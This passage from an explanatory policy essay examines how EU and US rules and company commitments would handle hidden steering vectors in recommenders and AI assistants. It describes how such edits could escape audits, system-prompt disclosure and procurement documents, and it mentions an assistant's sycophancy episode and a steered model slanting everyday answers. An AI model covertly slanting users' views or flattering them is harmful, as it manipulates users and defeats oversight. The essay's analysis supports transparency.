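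Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a user's interests. This protects people from edits based on their personal data. But a platform could still use a constant vector to push everyone towards local news, because that doesn't require profiling. It could apply the vector to both versions, so a user who switched to avoid personalisation might still be steered.

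Regulators can order a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. Vetted researchers can request data to study risks to society, and they might find a sudden rise in how much local news people saw. But they can't tell from that data whether steering caused the rise, and they have no general right to run the recommender with and without a steering vector.

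The Digital Services Act applies to an assistant only if it counts as a platform or search engine, or forms part of one. Under an explanatory passage in the Omnibus, AI systems inside the largest services are assessed first through the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act requires. The passage also allows authorities enforcing either that Act or the AI Act to use information obtained under the other only if the company agrees. If the company refused, a regulator that found hidden steering while enforcing the AI Act might have to gather the evidence again for a case about the platform's risk assessment.

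### Political neutrality in US government contracts

The US government's rules apply only to models that federal agencies buy. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

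A hidden partisan vector would break this rule as clearly as a hidden instruction would, but agencies would have difficulty detecting it. The order lets companies show openness through documents such as the system prompt, specifications and evaluations, and directs agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding weights or other sensitive technical data. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 calls for documents such as model cards and a way for users to report biased answers. A company could supply all of this without disclosing the vector, and an agency that relied on the documents would have no reason to suspect it.

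If the agency did find out, it could end the contract and charge the company for the cost of removing the model. That gives suppliers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't protect members of the public who use a different version of the same assistant.

The order also shows why neutrality is hard to define. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The order's supporters and critics would disagree about whether this removes a slant or adds one. An engineer who steered a model away from those ideas could claim to comply with the rule, but others could reasonably accuse the engineer of breaking it.

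### What companies have promised

Several leading developers have published commitments on political fairness. OpenAI states in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, that an assistant shouldn't steer users to pursue its own agenda. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Its definition of bias included presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and using language that inflames a user's political views.

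Anthropic published a different test in November 2025, using 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, and the test checks whether the model's two answers are equally good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Others can repeat published tests, but an assistant could treat both sides' explicit requests equally and still slant its answers to everyday questions, as Tam's steered model did when asked where to live.

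Google has concentrated on manipulation. Its safety rules include an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper from Google, measures how often a model uses manipulative cues and how it affects people. Testing effects on people is clearly better than testing answers alone. But a threshold for severe harm would not restrict Google itself from making small commercial or political edits to its models.

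Promises to disclose changes are less common. After the sycophancy episode in 2025, OpenAI said it would announce updates to ChatGPT's models even if it expected them to be subtle. Read literally, that promise should cover a new steering vector that changes ChatGPT's behaviour, although OpenAI might apply it only to new versions of a model. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI has published Grok's, but system prompts would not reveal an edit to a model's activations.

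### A notice that users could understand

Most users would learn little from a published steering vector, so the local news platform could instead post a short notice: "Since March, we have recommended more local news to everyone in this country. It now makes up about 5% of feeds, up from 2%. Here is how we decide which outlets are local, and here is how to turn this off." Users could then object to the aim, the definition of local or the amount, and journalists could check whether the figures looked right.

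Regulators would need more, including the vector, its strength, the rules for when it applies and a dated record of every change. An operator could keep those details confidential if publishing them would help people evade a safeguard. Requiring a notice for every technical adjustment would give users too many trivial notices, so a sensible rule would apply to edits that deliberately change which viewpoints, products or sources people see, or how attached they become to an assistant. It should also cover prompts, retraining and ranking rules, so that an operator couldn't avoid it by making the same change another way.
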